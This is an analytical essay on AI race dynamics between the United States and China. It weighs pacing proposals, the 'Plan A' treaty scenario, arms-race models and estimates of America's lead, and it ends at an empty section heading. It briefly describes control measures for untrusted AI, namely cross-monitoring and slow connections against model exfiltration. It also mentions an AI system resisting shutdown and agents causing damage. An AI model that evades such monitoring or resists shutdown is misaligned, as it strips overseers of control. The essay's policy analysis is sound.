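1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because of legal obstacles such as antitrust law.
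3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once, without waiting for other companies, and has since begun working with such evaluators. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for legislation. Its main new element is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The limit falls at roughly the point where MAIM would have rivals threaten sabotage, but a country's own law would enforce it.

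His China policy is meant to make the second step safe. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, guard better against model theft, and stop Chinese developers from distilling American models without permission. If these measures hold China back, American companies can slow down somewhat without being overtaken. Anthropic has likewise argued that democracies must lead in AI, and that their main task is to avoid wasting their advantage in computing power. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei wrote in January, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," and named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States.

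The plan becomes hard to believe at the third step. Washington would be asking Beijing to sign an agreement on the speed of AI while trying to keep China behind, and a government that worries about relative gains has little reason to accept. Amodei welcomes the hotline that the United States has agreed with China for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but doesn't limit what either country builds. Without the third step, America can slow down under the plan only as much as its lead allows.

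Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. Like Katzke and Futerman, he doubts that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh those factors. Amodei replies that careful developers can build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But he also argues against stopping on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that reason would apply just as strongly if Anthropic changed its mind about safety.

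Amodei and Zvi also disagree about Anthropic's own part in the race. Amodei says the company leads by example. He asks recruits who chose it for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits that being in front also speeds up the field. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that rivals therefore copy Anthropic's speed as well as its precautions, and that even its precautions are badly inadequate.

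### Plan A

The most ambitious attempt to reconcile the two sides is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published two months before Amodei's first essay. It presents its recommended course, "Plan A", as a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its named authors are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the group. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries behave as they normally would and try to thwart it when they have an incentive to.

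The agreement is supposed to work even if each side expects the other to cheat as much as it can. A few companies design nearly all advanced AI chips and a few factories make them, so the two governments would first take joint control of the supply. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres, and they expect to find 98.5 per cent of them. All these chips would go to licensed sites that the other side's inspectors can audit. Each side would keep its newest computers where the other can reach them, so a country that broke the agreement could quickly lose the machines it hoped to race with. Plan A borrows this idea from deterrence, but each side would agree in advance to be vulnerable.

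Companies keep training and selling AI at the monitored sites under a ceiling on capability, which the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as able as the best human experts. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is to spread development over "maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year. During that time, very large numbers of AI systems work on the control problem. Because nobody assumes these systems are trustworthy, their data centres have outside connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything they do.

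Alexander gives several reasons for not waiting much longer than this. Treaties decay. Russia suspended the New START nuclear weapons treaty in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The project's forecasters estimate that a secret programme using the missing 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, but it would get there eventually. Better technology will also eventually let people train dangerous systems on ordinary university hardware, and inspectors could not find every such machine. Aschenbrenner made a similar point about breakout in 2023 and concluded that a halt could not last. Plan A concludes that the two countries should use a temporary halt productively.

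They also limit economic growth that relies on AI to monitored zones, because states care about how their gains compare with their rivals'. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase ninefold within ten years.

Kokotajlo's team worked hardest on explaining why China would agree. They argue that China shares some of the fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. But the same reasoning makes a tie unattractive to whichever country is ahead, and President Trump has boasted of America's lead. The team avoids this problem in their story by writing in a wise American president. A commenter on the announcement doubted that politicians would even connect AI safety with relations with China, and thought that a government alarmed about AI would be more likely to take over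 the companies. The team presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a forecast, so they don't have to show that Washington will adopt it. The plan does, however, require Washington to be able to carry it out for over a decade, through several presidential elections.

People who value decentralisation have other reasons to object. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander answers the fear that controlling chips means watching everyone's computer. By Plan A's estimate, training one frontier model on consumer devices would require linking 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do in secret. Inspectors can therefore leave home computers alone, at least until consumer hardware becomes much more plentiful. This is a good answer about privacy, but it doesn't address how much power the plan gives to two governments, one of them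 a dictatorship, while other countries are more or less observers. People who share Cowen's distrust of central control are also unlikely to be reassured that, around 2040, the governments would give AI systems the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, once they are very certain that the systems are trustworthy.

Some readers think the plan is too permissive. The document also describes a stricter "Plan S", whose supporters want to delay superintelligence for more than 25 years. One author said under AI Futures Project's announcement that Plan S might be the better plan. According to Timewell, there is also a "Plan B", in which the United States sabotages China if it cannot get an agreement.

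### The cost of treating AI as a security matter

Hendrycks and colleagues say that the most effective way to deal with AI is to view it as a national-security issue. Others think this does harm. In 1998 the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde used the word *securitisation* for the process in which leaders justify measures outside normal politics by presenting an issue as a threat to survival. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised a similar worry about AI in 2018, warning that talk of a race could push states into cutting corners on safety, even if nobody had been racing before.

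American writing about AI as a weapon does reach Chinese readers. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times* treated Amodei's essay as a bid for hegemony. It is harder to show that such writing causes the race, because China's government published a plan in July 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, long before Aschenbrenner or the U.S.-China commission wrote about the subject. Talk of weapons may still have affected what the two countries compete over. A country can try to lead in medical or industrial AI without alarming its rivals much, but a declared bid for dominance gives them a reason to respond in kind.

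The danger of secrecy has a clearer precedent. In October 1949 the scientists advising the US Atomic Energy Commission recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Their report was secret, and President Truman ordered the work to go ahead three months later, before the public could weigh their advice. A classified AI project could likewise keep outside researchers from checking its methods of control. Amodei's embedded evaluators would be much less useful if they could report their findings only to officials in a hurry.

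Plan A tries to avoid this by making research public, so that no company can hide a dangerous breakthrough and no government can secretly train a model to be loyal to it. A commenter under the same announcement objected that AI had advanced so fast because research was published openly. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic built on it. He wanted security clearances, criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods, and Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. One of the plan's authors replied that such rules would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the two governments knew a very efficient way to build superintelligence, each could use it without the other knowing. Secrecy could therefore undermine a treaty as well as public debate, though publishing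 such a method would give it to everyone else too.

All four plans need security officials, whether to guard models, detect secret projects or inspect data centres. Officials who have pushed for a new weapon can also later help to limit arms. Paul Nitze, who had argued for building the hydrogen bomb, helped to negotiate the 1972 treaty that restricted American and Soviet missile defences.

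## Whether AI-risk advocates do neglect national security

All four plans address rival states, even the ones written by people who most fear losing control of AI. The charge that advocates ignore national security is therefore wrong about at least some of them. It could still be right about the older, better-known writings from which most people learn the advocates' case. Much of that work comes from a small circle of researchers who worried about AI long before governments did.

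### What the main writings cover

That circle had a mathematical model of an AI race by 2013. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also feel some enmity, *e*, towards one another, ranging from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

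Suppose nobody knows how skilled anyone is, and one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so teams take less care when there are more of them or when they are more hostile. With *μ* at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

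| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing how close a rival is makes disaster more likely, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety precautions to stay ahead. This result ought to interest defence planners, who usually want to know as much as possible about a rival. But the model leaves out what planners would do with that knowledge, such as checking an agreement or threatening sabotage. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust "between nations", merging projects and considering agreements not to race, but they don't discuss who would enforce such agreements.

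Bostrom discussed many more of these issues in *Superintelligence* (2014). He compared how far the runner-up lagged in earlier races between states, such as the race for the atomic bomb, and considered whether a government would notice a leading AI project and take it over. He also set out the argument that blocking research is futile because somebody, somewhere, will do it anyway. Grace (2022) quotes this passage in *Let's think about slowing down AI* and interprets him as rejecting the argument. Bostrom published the passage nine years before Senator Rounds raised much the same worry at the Senate hearing.

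Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, wrote her essay mainly for people who already feared AI. She complained that they had hardly considered slowing it down, and one reason she had heard for not doing so was that America would lose an arms race. So before 2022 many of them had accepted the critics' argument about rivals. Instead of trying to slow AI, they worked on making it safe, and some joined the companies building it. The charge that they never thought about China is wrong about them, though it may fit some later campaigners.

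Her reply includes a spreadsheet model of an AI race. In one example, a badly made AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in mediocre values. A country faces a rival that puts all its effort into speed. If the country puts all its effort into safety, its chance of winning falls from 50 per cent to zero, but half of its safety work helps the rival. Grace finds that the country should still choose safety, because making the rival's AI safer is worth more than a chance of winning.

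A planner would object to the payoffs. In this example, a rival that wins with a safe AI brings about the best possible future 95 per cent of the time. Somebody who thinks Chinese dominance would be nearly as bad as catastrophe would enter very different numbers, and racing would look better.

Grace also lists valuable technologies that countries have held back, including human cloning, which very different countries have barely pursued even without an explicit agreement. This is good evidence that states don't build everything they can. But cloning offers little military advantage, and several states built the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons that are also on her list. Her better argument is that if the US would slow down were it not for China, then China is well placed to propose that both countries slow down.

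Her 2023 article for Time, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, is a shorter version of the argument about incentives. She compares humanity to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person considers sprinting because he thinks he would sprint more carefully than Bob, who might sprint too. She says that countries can make commitments and observe whether others keep them, but doesn't explain how. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asks what the practical obstacle is, when four of the people apparently caught in the race themselves say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk.

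The 2023 pause letter is the least detailed of the well-known texts. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter called for a "verifiable" moratorium without explaining how anyone would verify it.

A week later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, went much further in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023). He asked for a halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. He wanted countries to agree to stop the training from moving elsewhere, and to track every graphics chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he thought others should be willing to destroy the cluster by airstrike. He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

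Yudkowsky clearly addressed enforcement, but he also wanted diplomats to "frame nothing as a conflict between national interests" and called anyone who talks of arms races a fool. This is probably the best evidence for the charge that AI-risk advocates neglect national security. His position makes sense if superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, but a government that doubts this will still see a conflict of interests, even if it is told not to.

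In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that force should be a last resort against a country that refuses. MIRI has also drafted a treaty that gives more detail.

| Text | Rival states | Enforcement | Incentives to race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, 2013 | Raised | Absent | Argued in depth |
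| Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Argued in depth | Raised | Argued in depth |
| Grace, 2022 essay | Argued in depth | Raised | Argued in depth |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Absent | Raised | Raised |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 article | Raised | Raised | Raised |
| Grace's article in Time, 2023 | Raised | Raised | Argued in depth |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 book | Raised | Argued in depth | Raised |

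These ratings are judgements, and a longer text has more room for argument. Still, a critic who has read only the pause letter has seen the weakest case among the texts rated.

Academic work on governing AI discusses security more. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and found discussions of deterrence, secrecy, prestige and clubs of advanced states. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even wartime security would not preserve enough of a lead to leave safety work until the end. This counts against Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and then use it for safety work.

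However, the review can't show that advocates as a group think about security. Hatz selected works because they drew on nuclear history, so deterrence was likely to come up, and some of the works are by security researchers who have never asked for a halt.

### What a planner would still find missing

Allies get little attention in the texts that call for a halt, though a deal between superpowers can frighten them. In 1977 the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, warned that American-Soviet talks on long-range missiles did nothing about the shorter-range Soviet missiles that could hit Europe. Two years later NATO decided to put new American missiles there. Japan or South Korea might similarly ask what an AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would do for them, particularly if America had been relying on better AI to offset China's larger number of ships.

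Yudkowsky's threat of airstrikes is only a start on deterrence. He doesn't explain why a nuclear-armed country would believe the threat, or what should happen after that country retaliates. Deterrence is even harder if the weapon is software. Wright (2026) points out in *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one* that a cyberattack, unlike a missile, usually doesn't reveal where it came from, so the attacker may not expect retaliation.

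His threat also depends on good intelligence. Suppose, with invented figures, that spies are watching 100 suspicious data centres, two of which are secretly training forbidden systems. If the spies identify 90 per cent of the guilty sites and accuse 5 per cent of the innocent ones, they will on average report 1.8 guilty sites and 4.9 innocent ones, so nearly three quarters of the airstrikes would hit the wrong target. This is a realistic worry, since the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist.

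Domestic politics can also block a treaty that diplomats have agreed on. President Clinton signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996, and the Senate rejected it three years later. Grace discusses domestic politics, but mainly as a source of pressure to slow down. She argues that ignorant regulators can still slow an industry, since making something run badly takes less understanding than making it run well. Her argument is plausible for companies but less so for armed forces, given the exemptions that worry Buterin.

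The remaining gap concerns leaders who don't behave as assumed in the models, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, became the main example in early 2026. His department had accepted Anthropic's contract terms but then wanted the company to drop some of them. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) reports that the administration then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously applied only to foreign companies. The label also barred the Pentagon's contractors from dealing with Anthropic. The administration also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which might have let it force Anthropic to remove safeguards from its models. These two measures contradict each other, because the first treats Anthropic as too dangerous to buy from and the second treats it as a supplier the government must have.

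The writer Casey Mock saw a "blind spot" among rationalists here. He wrote that they "cannot model the messy Pete Hegseths of the world" because they expect leaders to understand their own interests and act on them, and so don't account for bad faith, impulsiveness and petty rivalry. New Savanna's *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026) quotes his essay at length.

Mock is right about the formal models, in which every player knows its payoffs and maximises them, but he is less fair to the prose. Grace allows for irrational people and discusses stigma, imitation and public shaming at length, none of which requires anyone to calculate. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, Scott Alexander discusses Hegseth's motives. He had heard that Anthropic was the only AI company integrated into the Pentagon's classified systems, so switching would be annoying, and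 he thought Hegseth's ego was bruised because somebody had refused him.

So advocates can recognise such a leader, but they find it much harder to plan for one. Alexander also contributed to Plan A, whose story depends on a wise American president. An inspection regime that must last a decade would probably have to survive at least one defence secretary who punishes a supplier out of pique. Critics who want a race have the same problem, because that person would control the winner's AI.

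### What security analysts say about losing control

Security analysts have also neglected the risks that concern the advocates, but they haven't ignored them. A 2025 paper by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND describes five hard national-security problems that human-level AI might create: sudden "wonder weapons", shifts in the balance of power, amateurs who could make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act as agents in their own right, and instability. The fourth includes a system that resists being switched off so that it can pursue its goal. A planner who takes all five seriously faces a difficult choice between hurrying to develop a wonder weapon first and going more slowly to avoid creating an uncontrollable agent.

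Others think the danger is imaginary. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025), an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, puts the chance of human-level AI in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. Jon Lindsay, who studies cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, argues that AI can collect data, make predictions and guide weapons, but that people must still judge what matters, since computers "don't give a damn". He also thinks that companies, defence contractors and officials all benefit from exaggerating what AI can do.

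Lindsay worries instead about ordinary organisational failures. Commanders might trust a system too much, start a war because they expect AI to win it quickly, or stop developing their own judgement. These are good reasons for caution about military AI, whatever one thinks of superintelligence. His argument about caring is weaker, because a system can do great damage without caring about anything, as OpenAI's agents showed in July. It also doesn't need to beat humans at everything, which is the standard Lindsay uses when he calls human-level AI so unlikely.

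Lindsay also complains that Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie contradict themselves in their book on AI by predicting both order and chaos. But the passages he quotes show that Kissinger, one of the best-known strategists of the Cold War, took loss of control seriously. In them, the three men warn that unmanaged AI could endanger its creators and that humanity might "lose control of an existential race".

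American officials who have worked on AI often concentrate on America's lead in the technology. Wright listened to a podcast about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The guests were Ben Buchanan, who had been the Biden administration's special adviser on AI, and Michael Sulmeyer, who had run cyber policy at the Pentagon under Biden. Neither mentioned an international agreement on AI cyberweapons. Buchanan doubted that norms would prevent people from using AI to make biological weapons, and said that building an American lead was "near and dear" to his heart. Their former colleague Chris McGuire wrote in the Financial Times that cybersecurity depends on maximising the lead over China.

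Wright thinks the officials are missing dangers that both countries share. A terrorist group might obtain an AI hacker that copies itself across borders, or one government might mistake a software failure for an attack and strike back. Wright favours cooperation and chose examples that support it, and one podcast is weak evidence about officials, as one open letter is about advocates. But the officials did discuss a dangerous AI without mentioning a treaty. This resembles the omission critics complain about in the advocates' letter on AI, which didn't mention China.

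Surveys would be better evidence, but the best-known ones are of AI researchers. Grace surveyed more than 550 of them in 2022 and reported in Time that nearly half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Comparable figures for defence officials are hard to find.

Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had 214 national-security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and gave language models the same decisions. The humans and the models broadly agreed but differed significantly in the particular actions they chose. This is useful to planners considering advice from AI, but it doesn't show whether the experts feared losing control of AI.

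RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise comes closer. Its players act as the president's senior security advisers during deadly cyberattacks and have to work out whether a hostile state, terrorists or runaway AI is responsible. They need to know because retaliation that might stop a state would not deter a runaway AI.

Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues (2024) described 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players lead governments and technology companies as AI improves. Races made the situation less stable, and players often reached international agreements but struggled to keep them. Weak cybersecurity also mattered a lot. These results come from facilitators' observations over four years rather than a controlled experiment, and not every player was an official, but they suggest that people playing governments consider both racing and making deals.

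### Whether the warnings backfired

A critic could concede that advocates have studied Cold War history and still think they have made matters worse. Landau-Taylor (2025) gives the most detailed version of this claim in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. He argues that advocates inspired people to build superintelligence by spreading the belief that it is possible and enormously powerful.

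Landau-Taylor's evidence is mostly about who knew whom. Peter Thiel, a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, met DeepMind's founder at one of its events and became the company's first investor. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and months later helped found OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about AI risk, directed $30 million to OpenAI. Several OpenAI staff then left over safety concerns and started Anthropic. Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two leading advocates whether their campaign might speed up AI, and both admitted that it might.

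Sam Altman supported part of this account in 2023, when he wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people at OpenAI interested in powerful AI and had done more than anyone to speed up its development, though he may have been teasing. It's hard to say how much later powerful AI would have arrived without these companies. The Google design they built on came from translation research, and Chinese developers have had their own commercial reasons. The warnings probably brought money and talent to the field earlier, but that is a smaller effect than causing the race.

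Landau-Taylor also predicts that if advocates convince Washington that AI is the key to the future and too dangerous for private companies, it will develop the technology for the armed forces, as he says it has done with every powerful new technology for a century. The U.S.-China commission's call for its Manhattan Project ten weeks earlier fits this prediction. But "every" is too strong, because President Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, though only after more than 25 years of work.

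Mock makes a similar claim about Hegseth. He compares advocates to advertisers who show a child endless commercials for a toy and are then surprised when the child wants it. But the Pentagon had been using AI to analyse drone footage since 2017. Alexander's explanation, that switching suppliers was a nuisance, also doesn't require Hegseth to have absorbed any ideas about superintelligence. Mock adds that nearly all of the advocates' predictions have been wrong, but he wrote that four months before the July break-ins, the kind of event advocates had predicted.

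Werner (2024) offered a rival explanation in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, published five months before Landau-Taylor's essay in the same magazine. She blames the leading laboratories and their investors, who had increasingly presented AI over the previous two years as a contest that only one side can win. She thinks this attracts government support but gives China a reason to race. Companies gain from that support, so they had a motive to talk this way even if nobody had warned of extinction. The two accounts are compatible, since some of those companies had learned from people who feared AI how powerful it might become.

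Landau-Taylor also doubts that a delay would help. He thinks American institutions are declining, so a government in 2035 might handle superintelligence worse than one in 2025. Grace argues instead that extra years give politics and public opinion a chance to change, as opinion about Covid-19 did in February 2020. Neither can show whether institutions will get better or worse. But many advocates want the time mainly for technical research, and research results usually accumulate even while governments get worse. Landau-Taylor's argument is therefore much stronger against people who expect wiser politicians than against those who expect better methods of control.

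Government involvement could also help safety research. Private companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, so public money might increase safety work by a much larger proportion than it increased the models' power. But governments also bring secrecy and compulsion, and the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic could have led to weaker safeguards.

The forecast has come partly true, since President Trump accepts that AI will be immensely powerful but not that it could escape control. Warning people of both can backfire like this when they accept only the part about power. Advocates could respond by saying less about power and more about specific failures, such as the July break-ins, which led legislators to ask for mandatory rules rather than a crash programme. Saying nothing would achieve little now, because the companies and their investors would keep telling governments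 how powerful AI will be.

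## What a lead is worth and whether slowing would lose it

The case for racing depends on the factual claims that a lead in AI would give a country lasting power over its rivals and that America would lose its lead by slowing down. Officials repeat these claims far more often than they defend them.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

Writers on AI call a lead a *decisive strategic advantage* if it is large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, one of the "Situational Awareness" essays, Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence would give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and that a dictatorship could use that advantage to conquer the world.

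Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, shares the planners' fear that such a lead could be permanent because better AI helps build the next AI. Thiessen (2026) quotes him in *The AI danger that matters most?* and contrasts AI with Cold War missiles, which America could build faster if it fell behind.

A made-up example shows how quickly a lead in AI could grow. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes a year to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. A rival works equally fast but starts six months later. After 18 months the leader has built two generations and the rival has built one. After 22½ months the leader has built four and the rival still has one. The rival is still six months behind, but the gap in ability has grown from one generation to three.

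A three-generation lead in AI would not necessarily let a country defeat a nuclear power, though. James Fearon makes this point in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection published by RAND. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it too dangerous to invade. Fearon argues that AI could make a country enormously rich without enabling it to defeat a nuclear rival. To do that, the country would have to destroy almost all of the rival's weapons in a surprise attack or stop almost all of them from arriving.

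A surprise attack would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Nobody could rehearse the whole operation, and the defender could add decoys. As an invented example, suppose an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 weapons. The chance of destroying all 200 is about 13 per cent. If the chance for each weapon is 99.9 per cent, the chance of destroying them all rises to 82 per cent, but a leader would have to trust an untested estimate and accept almost a one-in-five chance of losing a city.

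This calculation assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently, but a single cyberattack on the rival's command system might disable every weapon at once. Fearon replies that states can disconnect these systems from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes, and that an attack on communications would disable the weapons only temporarily. He thinks perfect missile defence is even harder. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities. American missile defences seem to have encouraged Russia to develop a nuclear-powered torpedo that avoids them. Fearon makes one exception, for an AI that could control the minds of another country's leaders, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five biggest problems.

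His argument is strong against the sudden conquest of a nuclear power but weaker against smaller uses of a lead. He acknowledges that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He compares a crisis between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more has an advantage. Few governments would accept much of that risk over money. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* imagines China using much better AI to hack American banks and erase people's savings. The United States could not easily hack back, because the same AI would defend China, and a threat of nuclear retaliation would be hard to believe. A lead could therefore be worth a great deal without being decisive.

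Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that fear of losing a deterrent could provoke an attack even if the deterrent was safe. If leaders accepted Fearon's argument, they would have less reason to attack or race, and he concludes that being first is not worth an intensive arms race. He takes no view on AI systems that are themselves a threat to security. His countermeasures would not help much against them, because a runaway AI has no cities that retaliation could threaten.

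### Whether speed or parity would be safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the RAND collection that faster development could make great-power relations more stable. She thinks the most dangerous period comes before human-level AI arrives, when governments know it is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. The United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when each was deeply uncertain about the other. Kreps would shorten the equivalent period for AI. She also expects the finished systems to help leaders foresee how a rival might react to a blockade, or how sanctions might damage their own economy.

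Her argument depends on openness as well as speed. She assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through published test results and the amount of compute in use, but a race gives them reasons to hide both. She concedes that China might prefer secrecy. Openness also doesn't require speed, since outside evaluators of the kind Amodei wants could reduce uncertainty about laboratories that were slowing down.

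Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the next chapter that speed is itself dangerous. Companies sometimes used to hold back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. Kreps put human-level AI 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, going faster could not shorten her dangerous period by much.

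Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, suggests in the council's podcast *The AI Trilemma* that somewhat more powerful Chinese AI might be stabilising, because the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so when no other country had them. This is thin evidence. America kept its monopoly for another four years without using a bomb again, and India and Pakistan fought a limited war in 1999, after both had tested nuclear weapons. Parity may still deter a deliberate attack through fear of retaliation. It doesn't protect against losing control of an AI system, and could make that more likely if two governments are running dangerous systems. Mallaby worries more about criminals and terrorists, since he expects a Chinese company to match Anthropic's Mythos and let anyone download the result.

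He also doubts that the first country to build human-level AI would win, because companies and armed forces will take time to adopt it and will need data centres to run it. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, says in Homeland Security Newswire's *Who'll Win AI Race?* that the race has no finish line. He compares the best models to a car that can do 500 miles an hour, which interests racing drivers but makes no difference to most people. But he makes exceptions, including cybersecurity, the one defence planners care about most.

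Tyler Cowen, who argued in 2023 that AI could prolong American dominance, now expects a stalemate. In The Long Game's *AI With a Western Soul* (2026), he says that China will probably stay about a year behind in models but ahead in energy, and that AI spreads too easily for anyone to keep a big lead. If so, America would lose less from a pause than his earlier argument suggested, although he also has other objections to pausing.

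### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of America's lead range from two or three months, according to The Cipher Brief's opinion article *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, to a year, according to Cowen. One of the more careful estimates comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index and measures how long ago the best American model reached the best Chinese model's current score. Since 2023 that gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

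ChinaTalk would add about two months to Epoch's estimate of the gap, because Epoch dates models by their public release. OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese laboratories seem to release theirs quickly. A policymaker might also want to know how long China will take to reach today's American level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls this the forward-looking gap and warns that it is a forecast. This gap will be longer than seven months if Chinese progress slows, and shorter if progress speeds up.

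Another Epoch AI comparison finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026. This gap measures how soon anyone can download a comparable model, whichever country it comes from, so it does not show that China has gained three months.

Tests of particular skills can give yet another impression. Noahpinion reports that the Chinese company Z.ai claimed its GLM-5.3 model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws in software, against 83.8 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Nobody has independently verified the result. Heffernan (2026) says in *United States vs China*, an article on an investment site, that a joint US-UK assessment found the cyber skills of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, significantly below those of the latest American models. The two findings concern different models and tests, so both could be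 right.

The smallest gap comes from a measure of people's preferences. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent, according to The Next Web (2026), which gives scores of 1,503 for the best American model and 1,464 for the best Chinese one. The scores work like chess ratings and are based on votes between pairs of anonymous answers. A 39-point difference means that people would prefer the American answer about 56 per cent of the time. This is evidence that the two models are about equally pleasant to talk to, but little evidence of which could plan a military operation.

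America is much further ahead in compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the American share of the world total at 77 per cent and the Chinese share at 12 per cent, a ratio of more than six to one. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the ratio at seven to one in November 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten to one. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the leading American laboratories have 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Some of these figures cover whole countries and others only the top laboratories, so they do not necessarily conflict.

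The RAND researcher Lennart Heim argued in 2025 that compute mattered more than the gap between models. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, he expected China to match American models that year, but on Epoch's index it didn't. He also pointed out, however, that a country needs chips to use a model widely, no matter how good the model is.

### The case that America can afford to slow down

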